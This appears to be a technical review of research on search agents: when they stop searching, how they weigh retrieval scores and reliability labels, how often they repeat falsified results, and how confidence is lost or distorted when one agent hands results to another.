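The judge stopped the agent early on 69 of those questions, and on 27 of them the agent didn't yet have the right answer. Stopping early turned only six correct answers into wrong ones, partly because the agent would have failed on many of the other questions anyway. Luo had chosen a threshold at which 91% of the judge's decisions to stop were right, but that figure came from just 11 decisions. On the new questions, only 62% of its decisions to stop were right.

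*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) instead stops the agent only when the evidence it has collected supports every claim needed for the answer. In the *Parasite* example, the agent would need evidence for both the director's name and his birth year. The method reduces redundant searches with little loss of accuracy, but the program needs a list of the required claims in advance.

### Searching on after useless results

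An agent can read its results, so it might not need an outside predictor to notice that a search has failed. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that agents usually recognize useless results but rarely act on that judgment. They gave agents HotpotQA questions and a limit of eight actions, and replaced every search result with a paragraph from an unrelated question. After each result, they asked the agent in a separate copy of the conversation whether the result was useful or useless, so that the question couldn't influence the original run.

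The agents called the results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

Changing the prompt didn't reliably fix this. Telling small models that they had eight actions made them answer, but mostly on the eighth, and doubling the limit moved their answers to the sixteenth. Showing them a running count of useless results didn't make them use it to decide when to stop. A rule in the surrounding program did work, by leaving answering as the only option after five useless results in a row. When every result was useless, the rule raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 40% to 51%. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose decision to stop depended partly on the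 evidence without help.

Unrelated paragraphs are easier to recognize than most real failures. When the researchers used paragraphs that were on the right subject but lacked the facts needed, the agents called 76% to 97% of them useless and still rarely stopped. The best limit on useless results also depends on how often a failing search recovers. In the main tests, searches recovered after at most three failures or not at all, so a limit of five didn't end any search that would have recovered.

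The search tool could also report that it found nothing reliable. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested this on 557 questions after removing the passages with the answers from a Wikipedia index. With a perfect detector of missing answers, the message raised the share of questions Qwen3-8B declined to answer from 15% to 91% on Natural Questions and from 12% to 97% on HotpotQA.

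A realistic detector based on 14 statistics of the BM25 scores did much worse, catching only 16% of the unanswerable Natural Questions and 37% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions. As a result, Qwen3-8B declined only 26% of the unanswerable questions in each dataset. These results are far below GeneralQPP's on the Czech regulations, perhaps because Wikipedia usually has other passages that closely match the query. The researchers had used Qwen3-8B's queries to set a cutoff that would limit false alarms to 5% of answerable questions, but with Claude Haiku 4.5, false alarms affected 12% to 14%. Haiku generally searches more often, which creates more chances for a false alarm.

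Even perfect detection barely changed the behavior of Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model. It declined at most 5% of the unanswerable questions and answered the rest from memory, getting 43% to 46% of all the unanswerable questions right.

### Looking for new documents

Deep research agents may run dozens of searches to answer one question. Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, studied seven of them and found that most soon stopped making progress, because their searches kept returning documents they had already seen. The researchers built a controller that monitors this through document novelty:

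$$\text{novelty}_t = \frac{|D_t \setminus D_{1:t-1}|}{|D_t|}$$

Novelty is the fraction of documents from search t that no earlier search returned. If three of five results are repeats, novelty is 0.4. The controller also tracks how much of the question the evidence covers and how different each query is from the one before.

The controller also compares each query with the user's original question and treats low similarity as a sign of drift. Novelty alone would be a poor guide, because a query on the wrong subject also finds new documents. All three searches in the Chris Cornell example returned only new passages, so each had a novelty of 1.

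After each search, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) uses these signals to decide whether to let the agent continue, tell it to answer, or give it a critique and a substantially different query. The table shows the results on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions.

| Agent | Accuracy without → with controller | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi-DR | 37.9% → 47.9% | 77.8 → 33.6 |
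| WebWeaver | 47.8% → 51.3% | 75.0 → 50.7 |
| ReAct | 35.7% → 39.1% | 35.3 → 25.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 32.0% → 34.9% | 50.3 → 36.8 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 23.0% → 26.4% | 28.3 → 27.0 |
| CPM-Explore | 30.5% → 29.7% | 29.6 → 21.7 |
| CPM-Report | 11.7% → 12.0% | 14.4 → 18.2 |

Some of the improvement could come from Claude, which writes the new queries, rather than from the signals. But WebWeaver and ReAct already run on the same Claude model, and both improved by more than three points.

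Tests that removed individual signals also suggest that novelty matters. When Soudani and colleagues removed the novelty signal, accuracy fell by 2 to 9 points for the four agents they report, and three of those agents did worse than with no controller. GLM-4.7, for example, stopped after 15 searches instead of 37. Removing the coverage signal changed accuracy by less than two points. The controller doesn't use the retriever's scores, although the researchers suggest adding them.

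Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, use novelty during training instead. They rate each search by a weighted average of its novelty and its effectiveness for the task. If the rating stays low for several searches, the model receives a message to stop. If it stays high and the model tries to stop too soon, the model receives a message to search once more. They gradually phase out these messages during training, so the finished model works without them. Its average accuracy on seven question sets was 9.4 points above one version of Search-R1 and about 5 points above a stronger one. Better stopping accounts for only part of this gain, because the method also controls how much of each passage the model sees. In tests with a smaller model, removing the stopping signals lowered average accuracy from 41.1% to 38.0%, and removing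 the control over passage length lowered it to 36.4%.

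## Do agents heed a reliability figure attached to a search result?

A program can apply a cutoff or a stopping rule without the model seeing a score. But some search tools also pass the score to the model, as Tavily does in its `score` field, and a developer might hope the model will then trust low-scoring results less. Nobody seems to have tested this by showing agents the same search results with different similarity scores. The closest experiments use other figures, such as reliability ratings, and the effects are mostly small. In the main experiment, agents repeated plausible false answers about 70% of the time even when every result was labelled as having low reliability.

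### How often agents repeat false results

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models a web search tool and 418 factual questions from FreshQA. The models ranged from small open ones, such as Gemma-4-12B, to commercial ones, such as Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each run went like this:

1. The agent writes a query, and Tavily returns up to five real results.
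2. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rewrites the titles and text to support a false answer that the researchers chose in advance. If no result addresses the question, it adds the false answer to the most relevant one.
3. The program discards any result that still contains the correct answer.
4. The agent reads what is left, searches again if it wants to (later results get the same treatment) and answers.

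The adoption rate is how often the final answer repeats the false answer, counting only runs in which the false answer reached the agent. The rate depended heavily on the kind of false answer.

| False answer | Example for Germany's chancellor | Average adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Once true, or easy to confuse with the truth | Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor | 68.0% |
| The correct answer to a different question | 11 | 12.6% |
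| Invented | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% |

For plausible false answers, the rate ranged from 41.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83.4% for GPT-5.4-nano.

An agent can reasonably adopt a search result when it couldn't have answered the question itself. Yang and colleagues therefore also looked at questions that a model had answered correctly without search in at least two of three attempts. On these, the models still switched to the plausible false answer 56.4% of the time. Switching can also be reasonable if the answer changes over time, because a search result may be newer than the model's training data. The clearest evidence of overreliance is that the models switched 53.9% of the time on questions whose answers never change. For example, all 14 models correctly answered without search that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey that went to space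 earlier.

Larger models did somewhat better. Yang and colleagues tested Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, on 90 of the questions. They adopted 49% to 59% of the plausible false answers. On questions they had answered correctly without search, the rate was 33% to 40%. Reasoning before answering also helped. The larger of two Qwen models adopted 57.7% with reasoning and 75.7% without it.

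The test is harsh because the editing leaves no correct results. On the real web, a false page usually appears alongside true ones. The 68.0% therefore measures how much agents trust search results that all agree, and agents probably accept false information less often in practice.

Across the search test and a similar one with a calculator, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false result included a warning. In the search test, the larger Qwen reasoning model adopted a plausible false answer in 670 runs. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 59.3% of those runs and the correct answer in 28.5%, but none of the final answers warned the user.

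### Reliability labels

Yang and colleagues then added a reliability label to the results with plausible false answers. In each run, every result had the same label: 0.10, 0.50, 0.95, "low" or "high". They also told the model to consider the stated reliability when choosing its answer. The baseline had neither the label nor this instruction. The table gives adoption rates in percent.

| Model | No label | Low | High | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
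|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 81.9 | 78.0 | 83.4 | 80.4 | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0 | 63.6 | 68.4 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.0 | 67.2 | 68.1 | 66.9 | 68.1 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.4 | 81.2 | 85.6 | 82.6 | 80.7 | 84.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81.4 | 67.2 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 66.8 | 72.5 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 67.7 | 64.4 | 69.2 | 64.2 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| Average | 75.4 | 70.3 | 74.9 | 71.5 | 71.8 | 73.7 |

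Gemma-4-31B adopted the false answer slightly more often with a reliability of 0.10 than with no label. On average, raising the figure from 0.10 to 0.95 increased adoption on the same questions by only 2.3 percentage points, and that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Labels in words had a larger effect. Adoption was 4.4 points higher with "high" than with "low", and this difference was statistically reliable.

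The six models didn't treat 0.10 as a 10% chance of being right. They answered about 53% of the questions correctly from memory, so a model that took the figure literally would usually have done better to ignore the search results.

Comparisons with the baseline are harder to interpret because the labels and the instruction were added together. GPT-OSS-20B adopted fewer false answers than at baseline even when the label was "high", which the label itself wouldn't explain. With the labels but no instruction, its rates were 79.7% for "high" and 78.1% for "low", much closer to its baseline of 81.4%. The instruction therefore seems to account for most of the change in this model. Averaged over the six models, adoption without the instruction was between 73.8% and 75.8% for every reliability label, and none of the differences was statistically reliable. A developer who adds a reliability field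 without mentioning it in the prompt can expect almost no effect.

Labels might matter more in ordinary use. All the results in a run had the same label, so a model couldn't use it to choose between them, only as a reason to fall back on memory or express doubt. Models might find it easier to use the labels when a result with a reliability of 0.95 contradicts one with 0.10. The rates also include questions the models couldn't answer from memory, where even a doubtful result may be the best available guess.

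### Asking the agent to check

Yang and colleagues also tried three instructions without labels on the same six models. The table shows how often the models adopted plausible false answers and how accurate they were when the search results were correct.

| Instruction | Adoption | Accuracy with correct results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% |
| Compare the results with what you already know | 67.6% | 90.9% |
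| If they conflict, search again in a different way | 70.0% | 94.2% |
| Tell the user about conflicting evidence | 72.0% | 93.3% |

The instruction to compare results with prior knowledge reduced adoption of false answers the most, but when the results were correct, it lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 90.7% to 71.5%. The model probably often skipped the search, since it received the false answer on only 204 of 418 questions under this instruction.

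Searching again didn't reduce accuracy, and on the same questions it lowered adoption by 4.0 points, as much as the "low" label with its instruction did. Most of the benefit came from three models, and GPT-5.4-nano did slightly worse. The program falsified the second search's results too, so that search couldn't find the correct answer, and the instruction may help more on the real web. In the calculator test, a similar instruction reduced adoption from 40.2% to 30.4%.

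The models may have more information about false results than they use. Yang and colleagues recorded the internal activity of three open models just after the calculator returned a number. A simple classifier could use this activity to tell correct numbers from false ones almost perfectly, even among numbers the models went on to accept (AUROC of at least 0.993). Pushing the activity in the direction associated with false results generally made the models accept results less often, but it often didn't lead to more correct answers. Several kinds of additional training on search questions improved the models only slightly or made them worse.

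### What is known about raw scores

The reliability labels were ratings that the researchers assigned, not similarity scores. The agents also saw raw similarity scores, because each Tavily result included its relevance score. When the editing model falsified a passage, the passage kept its original score. The researchers never varied these scores, so we can't tell from the results whether the models used them, but adoption was high even with the scores in view. In the label test, each result had both a relevance score and a reliability rating, perhaps 0.62 and 0.10, which may have made the rating harder to interpret.

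An earlier method, *R^2AG* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024), gives similarity scores to a language model as vectors instead of written numbers such as 0.85. It computes three similarities for each passage: to the query, to the passages ranked above it and to its neighbors in the list. A small neural network turns these into a vector, which the program inserts before the passage's text in the model's input. Ye and colleagues report better performance on five datasets, with only 0.8% more delay.

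This is weak evidence that models would benefit from seeing the scores as text. The network learns from labeled examples which patterns of similarity go with relevant passages, much as Veselý's GeneralQPP learns which patterns go with successful searches. A model given a bare score in its prompt hasn't had that training. The method also needs access to the model's input vectors, so it doesn't work with closed models.

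### A confidence figure that changed what agents did

Agents can respond strongly to a number, even a meaningless one. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) attached a confidence value to every tool result. The value applied to the agent's latest action, such as a command it had run, rather than to a retrieved passage. A small open model computed the value by reading the same context as the agent and estimating how likely the action was to be correct, based on the probabilities it assigned to the action's tokens and to a yes-or-no verdict.

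The experiment covered 193 tasks that require shell commands (NL2BASH) and 417 tasks in which the agent writes Python code to operate simulated apps (AppWorld). The most important condition is in the second row of the table, where the agent saw random numbers between 0 and 1.

| Attached to each tool result | Success on NL2BASH | Success on AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.9% | 59.5% |
| A random number | 44.0% | 72.7% |
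| The real confidence value | 51.8% | 73.1% |

On AppWorld, random numbers helped the agent as much as real confidence values, which were useless for predicting whether the task succeeded (AUROC 0.39 to 0.47). Perhaps any number in that position makes the agent more careful. Without the random-number condition, the experiment would have seemed to show that the confidence values were informative on both benchmarks.

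On NL2BASH, the real value helped more than a random one. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how errors appear. Faulty Python code usually produces an error message, so the agent already knows something went wrong. In published sample runs of NL2BASH, half of the wrong steps produced normal-looking output with no error message. The real and random values also had different distributions, which could account for some of the gap.

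A wrong search result resembles the second case, because nothing in it signals an error. The confidence value's AUROC on NL2BASH was only 0.64, not far above the 0.593 that the top similarity score reached for successful searches on ViDoRe, so a number can be useful without being very accurate. But an agent that doubts a command can correct it and run it again, whereas the agents in the label test had no better result to use. A developer who wants to know whether showing similarity scores helps an agent should include a run with random scores, as Zhao and colleagues did.

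### Do agents trust tools more than plain text?

If models simply trust whatever a tool returns, a figure inside the result may not matter much. The evidence suggests that this depends on the tool. In one test, Yang and colleagues gave the same six models the plausible false information in three ways: as a tool result, as something the user had found, and under a heading in the prompt. For search results, adoption was 75.4%, 77.4% and 82.7%, so the tool carried no extra authority. For calculations, it was 40.2%, 1.8% and 3.8%. Models that received a wrong number in the prompt almost always gave a different answer, but they accepted many wrong numbers from a calculator they had called themselves. (They also had no calculator in the other two conditions, so authority may not be the only cause.)

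Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for the color code of a made-up item. The model could answer or abstain, and its only evidence was a record that Bronder had planted. When a tool result contained a false code, the model repeated the code in 14 of 24 trials. When the false code was in an earlier statement by the assistant, the model repeated it in 0 of 22 trials. In a second run, the counts were 7 of 24 and 0 of 24.

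This apparent effect of tool authority disappeared in a third study, which made a fairer comparison. The user announced two records in advance, one as a tool result and one as plain text in the same message. The model adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the text. The deciding factor seems to be whether the conversation presents something as evidence for the task. Adopting the code was fairly reasonable, since the model had no other information about these items.

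The first study included a version with ten extra fields, one of which marked the record as "unchecked". The model still adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials. When the planted code was correct, the model gave it in 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the extra fields. The extra fields made the model reject correct records without protecting it from false ones, although the numbers are small and the study changed all ten fields together. In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a tool to check the code against a reliable source. The model used the tool in all 144 trials and always answered correctly.

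### Stronger models and learned tools

Some tools return a prediction with a confidence value, which is closer to what a retriever does. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave agents a graph neural network, a model that classifies items partly by their links to other items. The agents had to sort research papers into 40 categories using the papers' text and citations. One tool call returned a category with a confidence value, and another returned a score that flagged likely mistakes.

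The largest agent, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, gave the same category as the tool 97.6% to 99.2% of the time. It could make six calls per paper, but in 83% of cases it made only one and so did not receive the warning score. Agreement with the tool rose with model size, from about 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion.

Deferring to the network was usually sensible. Depending on the group of papers, the network was right 30% to 71% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter model without any tool was right 16% to 42% of the time. But for papers that mostly cite or are cited by papers in their own category, the model did better with a simpler tool that looked up the categories of linked papers. It was right 81% of the time with that tool, compared with 71% when it followed the network.

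Heeding the confidence value would not have helped much. Wang and Vemuri looked for a rule that uses the network's confidence and three other measurements to decide when to distrust it. They estimate that even a good rule would achieve at most about a third of the improvement that always picking the best option would bring.

All these models are small by current standards, so the trend may not continue. In Yang and colleagues' tests, larger models generally adopted fewer false results, though not with every tool. The results may differ because Wang and Vemuri's smallest models deviated from the tool largely because they used it poorly, rather than because they doubted it.

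### When bad results are worse than none

Agents that give little weight to warnings are more of a concern because bad results can do harm. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, compared agents that received correct evidence, misleading evidence or none, keeping the prompt and possible actions the same. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, scored from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the correct answer.

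| What the search returned | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct evidence | 44.8 |
| A misleading first result, then correct evidence | 39.1 |
| No evidence | 22.3 |
| Wrong passages on a related subject | 9.5 |
| Shuffled passages | 4.7 |

The search therefore had a utility of about +22 with correct evidence and about -13 with related but wrong passages. GPT-4o's score fell from 52.7 without evidence to 2.8 with shuffled passages. Some of this damage may come from agents that kept searching and never gave a usable answer, since other agents rarely stopped even after recognizing their results were useless. A single misleading result did much less harm, because later searches could correct it.

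Zhang and colleagues found that telling the agent to be skeptical brought only modest gains. An agent that rejects bad evidence has to answer from its own memory, so rejecting it helps only if that memory is good. Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.9 on HotpotQA without evidence, so its memory was almost no help there.

### Showing only the strong matches

A program can use the score to decide what the model is given, instead of asking the model to weigh the score. Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, tried this on the related problem of whether a small model can predict that it will answer correctly. If the prediction is that it won't, the system can send the question to a larger, more expensive model.

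The program asks the model whether it is confident that it can answer the question, then compares the probabilities of the tokens YES and NO:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}$$

Nguyen's system searches a collection of about 1,000 entries before prompting the model. It adds the results to the prompt only if their cosine similarity to the question reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the prompt is identical to one without retrieval. Nguyen designed it this way because telling the model that the search had found nothing relevant pushed it toward NO, even on questions it could answer from memory.

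The threshold mattered. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B on 931 difficult multiple-choice questions:

| Results shown to the model | Questions with results | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.562 |
| Similarity of at least 0.70 | 31% | 0.599 |
| Similarity of at least 0.60 | 83% | 0.511 |

With the lower threshold, the model saw many loosely related passages, and its confidence became almost useless. The gain at 0.70 is small and somewhat uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 0.562 for the version with retrieval too. Nguyen also chose the threshold by inspecting examples during development, so it may not suit other collections or embedding models. On a second set of questions, just 2.6% had a strong enough match in a collection of only 200 entries, and the method brought no improvement.

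The average probability of the answer's tokens was a better signal, with an AUROC of 0.650 to 0.714 across three small models. But the model has to write the answer first, which took 1.5 to 4.8 seconds. The self-assessment took less than a second, so a system could use it to send hard questions to the larger model before the small one starts writing.

Nguyen also tested the top similarity score alone, and it did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.413 to 0.426. The collection came from the same source as the questions, and the harder subjects, such as law, happened to have the closest matches. A high score therefore went with questions the models were more likely to get wrong.

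## How does unfounded confidence pass to later steps and agents?

When one agent hands a result to another, the second agent usually receives the conclusion without the reasons to doubt it. A weak search result can then become the basis for a detailed plan.

In a hypothetical case, a wildlife park wants to send 12 woodchucks by ferry and gives the job to a research agent and a planning agent.

1. The research agent searches for the number of woodchucks allowed per passenger. The official policy isn't in the collection. The top result, with a similarity score of 0.87, is a forum post by someone who remembers bringing four.
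2. The research agent reports: "The limit is four woodchucks per passenger."
3. The planning agent divides 12 by four, buys ferry tickets for three keepers, and books a van and hotel rooms to match.
4. The real limit is two, so half of the woodchucks can't board.

The retrieval score may be lost between the search and the report, or it may be passed on as "confidence" with no explanation, in a message such as `limit: 4, confidence: 0.87`. Passing it on like this could be worse than losing it, because 0.87 measures how closely the forum post matches the query, and the planning agent has no way to know that. LangChain's connector for Bedrock already relabels scores in this way.

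### Search raises confidence in wrong answers

Searching can make a model more confident even when it is wrong, so the research agent may not hedge even though its only evidence is a forum post. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on factual questions, with and without search, and on mathematics problems, with and without a tool that runs Python code. The model stated its confidence in each answer. The table gives its average confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three settings.

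| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, prompting only | Tool, after training to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search also raised the model's success rate on Natural Questions from 15.5% to 43.1% after training, but its confidence was less useful for spotting wrong answers.

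Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, while a search returns results whether or not they answer the question. They suggest that the model then mistakes having searched for having found the answer. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, because the model used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, so the subject changed along with the tool. The model was also badly overconfident when it ran code, averaging at least 87% confidence in its wrong answers.

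Training can reduce the problem. Xuan and colleagues gave search agents a reward that depends on both correctness and the stated confidence q, from 0 to 1:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\left(1-(1-q)^2\right) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The β values set how much confidence affects the score. If both are 1, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence but 0.04 at 20%. Even the least confident right answer scores 1, more than any wrong answer can.

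Under an earlier reward, right and wrong answers both earned zero if the model stated no confidence. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way had a low calibration error of 0.091 on Natural Questions, but its accuracy was only 22.3%. With the new reward, accuracy was 45.5% and calibration error was 0.303, compared with 43.1% and 0.528 for ordinary search training.

### How noisy passages distort confidence

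Retrieved passages also affect a model's confidence. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a passage with the correct answer, then added two more passages, both of the same kind.

When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, the models still chose an answer with about the same average confidence, but their calibration error rose sharply. When the extra passages were merely related to the question or irrelevant to it, average confidence went up. The models seem to have treated more text as stronger evidence. With ordinary retrieval of three Wikipedia passages per question, the average calibration error was above 0.4 for all four models tested.

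NOVA trains a model to follow three rules:

- If the passages contradict each other, answer from memory, with the confidence that memory justifies.
- If some passages are irrelevant, ignore them.
- If no passage helps, answer from memory.

To create the training data, Liu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write misleading, related and irrelevant passages for HotpotQA questions. Several times per question, the model being trained judged each passage and the set as a whole, then gave an answer and a confidence. A program kept the responses that judged the passages correctly and applied the right rule, and from these it chose the one whose confidence was closest to 100% for a right answer or 0% for a wrong one. This left about 2,000 examples for fine-tuning.

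The table shows averages over four models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, and four sets of questions.

| Method | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.405 | 0.66 |
| The three rules in the prompt | 0.350 | 0.64 |
| Training on answers and confidence only | 0.406 | 0.65 |
| NOVA | 0.296 | 0.73 |

Training on the same answers and confidence values without the reasoning didn't help, so the models apparently had to learn to judge the passages. NOVA also lowered the error from 0.277 to 0.198 when there were five passages instead of three, and from 0.49 to 0.30 when the passages came from the dense retriever Contriever, though the remaining errors are still large.

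NOVA might not have saved the woodchucks, because its training examples always pair a misleading passage with the correct one. The model therefore learns to react to contradictions between passages, but a single forum post has nothing to contradict it and seems to answer the question directly. Falling back on memory would help only if the model had already learned the limit.

### Asking the same question again

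A developer could have the research agent answer several times and flag any disagreement, as AB-RAG does with three samples. But if the agent reads the same forum post every time, it will probably keep answering "four".

Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, calls this retrieval-state lock-in and measured how common it is. With five samples per question, all five answers agreed in 59% of the errors with dense retrieval and 42% of the errors with a system that retrieves from a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts). No method that relies on disagreement can distinguish these errors from correct answers on which the samples also agree.

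Separate checks on the evidence and the retrieval still flagged most of the unanimous errors. When Julka accepted an answer only if the answer, the evidence and the retrieval all appeared low-risk, 91.9% of accepted answers were correct, compared with 69.7% of all answers. The stricter rule leaves the agent with fewer answers, but it would be more likely to catch the woodchuck case, because a check on the evidence could detect that the only source is a forum post.

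### Confidence laundering

If the research agent had doubts and considered both two and four before settling on four, its report would read the same as if it had been certain. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a general problem with handoffs. An agent has to commit to one query, one answer or one value in a form, and the result looks the same however uncertain the decision was. The next agent then trusts it too much.

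They illustrate the argument with an agent choosing among three search queries. It might give them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, or of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. In both cases it sends the first query. A later agent can't tell from the query alone which set of probabilities led to it, whatever method it uses. Later checks can still be useful, because the agent may notice other signs of trouble, such as poor results.

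The experiment tests a narrower claim. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters answered HotpotQA questions using Tavily's web search, 20 times per question. Shi and colleagues grouped the answers by meaning and computed their semantic entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \ln p_i$$

where p_i is the share of answers in group i. If all 20 answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, H is 0.69. A cutoff on H then divided the questions into "certain" and "uncertain". Finally, a predictor tried to recover this label from what the model might pass on.

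| What the model passes on | AUROC for recovering its uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 |
| Answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 |
| Answer and the model's internal state | 0.874 |

The description added far more to the answer than the score, which added little. A retrieval score alone would probably do worse, because the score in this test at least described the model's uncertainty about its answer.

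These results support the claim that handoffs lose information about uncertainty. They don't show that a second agent would make better decisions if it had that information, because the test used a predictor in place of the agent. The labels also measure consistency rather than correctness, so a model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times counts as certain. In a separate comparison, Shi and colleagues found that giving later models an uncertainty signal reduced their overconfidence, which bears more directly on how agents would behave.

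The planning agent would probably accept the report, since agents usually repeat plausible false search results even when a label marks them as unreliable.

### Five steps at 90%

The woodchuck plan depends on more than one step. Suppose it has five, the agents state 90% confidence in each, and a single failure ruins the plan. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five succeed is

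$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

A planner that looks only at the latest step would see 90%, although the whole plan is only slightly more likely to work than not. If the agents are overconfident and each step really succeeds 80% of the time, the chance is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

Overstating each step's chance of success by 10 percentage points can overstate the whole plan's chance by 26 points. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. Even if each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 50-step task has only a 61% chance of success.

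Multiplying like this is valid only if the steps are independent, and in the woodchuck case they aren't. If the limit of four is wrong, the number of tickets, the size of the van and the hotel booking are all wrong, and if it is right, they are probably all right. Suppose the limit has an 80% chance of being right and nothing else can go wrong. Each of the five steps then has an 80% chance of success, and so does the whole plan. Multiplying the five figures gives 33% because it counts the same doubt five times.

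Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, make the same point with a coin. If two steps both succeed when the coin lands heads, each has a 50% chance, and so does the pair. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, each still has a 50% chance, but they never both succeed. An agent that states 50% for every step is perfectly calibrated in both cases, and multiplying gives 25% in both cases, which is wrong each time. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the exact formula is

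$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes (Pearson's, not Spearman's). With two steps at 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 0.72 instead of 0.64.

For longer tasks, the correct product uses conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{all succeed}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{step } t \text{ succeeds} \mid \text{all earlier steps succeeded})$$

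Multiplying the confidence scores for each step overestimates a plan's chance of success when the planner is overconfident, and underestimates it when the steps tend to succeed or fail together. These errors can cancel. Suppose a planner gives each of five steps a score of 0.9 and multiplies them to get about 0.59. If each step actually succeeds 80% of the time overall, but about 93% of the time when all earlier steps have succeeded, the plan's real chance of success is also about 0.59.

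### Which error is larger in practice?

Lin and colleagues measured both overconfidence and correlation between errors, and found that which one matters more depends on the task. On short chains of questions, overconfidence was the larger problem, and multiplying the agents' stated confidence overestimated the chance of success. Errors were correlated in only one of four conditions, in chains where the steps shared a context, and that correlation was small and could be due to chance.

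The correlation was clearer in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, where each action depends on the results of earlier ones. It was positive for both models tested. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the steps' actual success rates underestimated the chance that every step so far had succeeded.

A developer therefore can't correct the product by always adjusting it in the same direction. With enough labeled runs, it may be better to estimate the success of the whole run directly. Lin and colleagues recommend doing this separately for early and late points in a run, because averaging across the whole run hid overconfidence that appeared only late. In their tests, an agent's stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

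The formulas above also assume that one failed step ruins the task. But an agent that reaches the ferry company's booking page, notices the mistake and searches again can still succeed. Passing uncertainty to later steps is useful partly because it makes such recovery more likely.

### When agents agree or remember

A park manager might add a third agent to check the limit. How much its agreement should raise the manager's confidence depends on where it gets its information. Suppose the limit is equally likely to be four or not four beforehand, and each agent is right 80% of the time. One "yes" to the question of whether it is four makes the odds 4 to 1. A second, independent "yes" makes them 16 to 1, or 94%. If the checker just repeats the research agent's report, the probability stays at 80%.

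Agents built on the same model and search index are likely to be only partly independent. Lin and colleagues describe a false consensus in which one confident, wrong message spreads through a group and leads many agents to vote for the same wrong answer. One proposed remedy estimates how each agent would have voted without seeing the others' messages, then gives less weight to votes that would have been different.

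Memory can have a similar effect. Lin and colleagues warn that an agent may store an uncertain guess and later present it as a fact, unless it stores its confidence too. Retrieval scores could make this worse. If the agent stores its guess as "The limit is four woodchucks per passenger", that sentence closely matches any future question about the limit, so it might score higher than the forum post it came from and appear at the top of the results.

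### What should cross a handoff?

The smallest addition is a single score, which takes only a few tokens and works with any model. But the planning agent can't tell from a low score whether to search again, ask the park for clarification or check a different source. A retrieval score would also need recalibrating first. In the laundering experiment, a score raised the AUROC only from 0.618 to 0.667.

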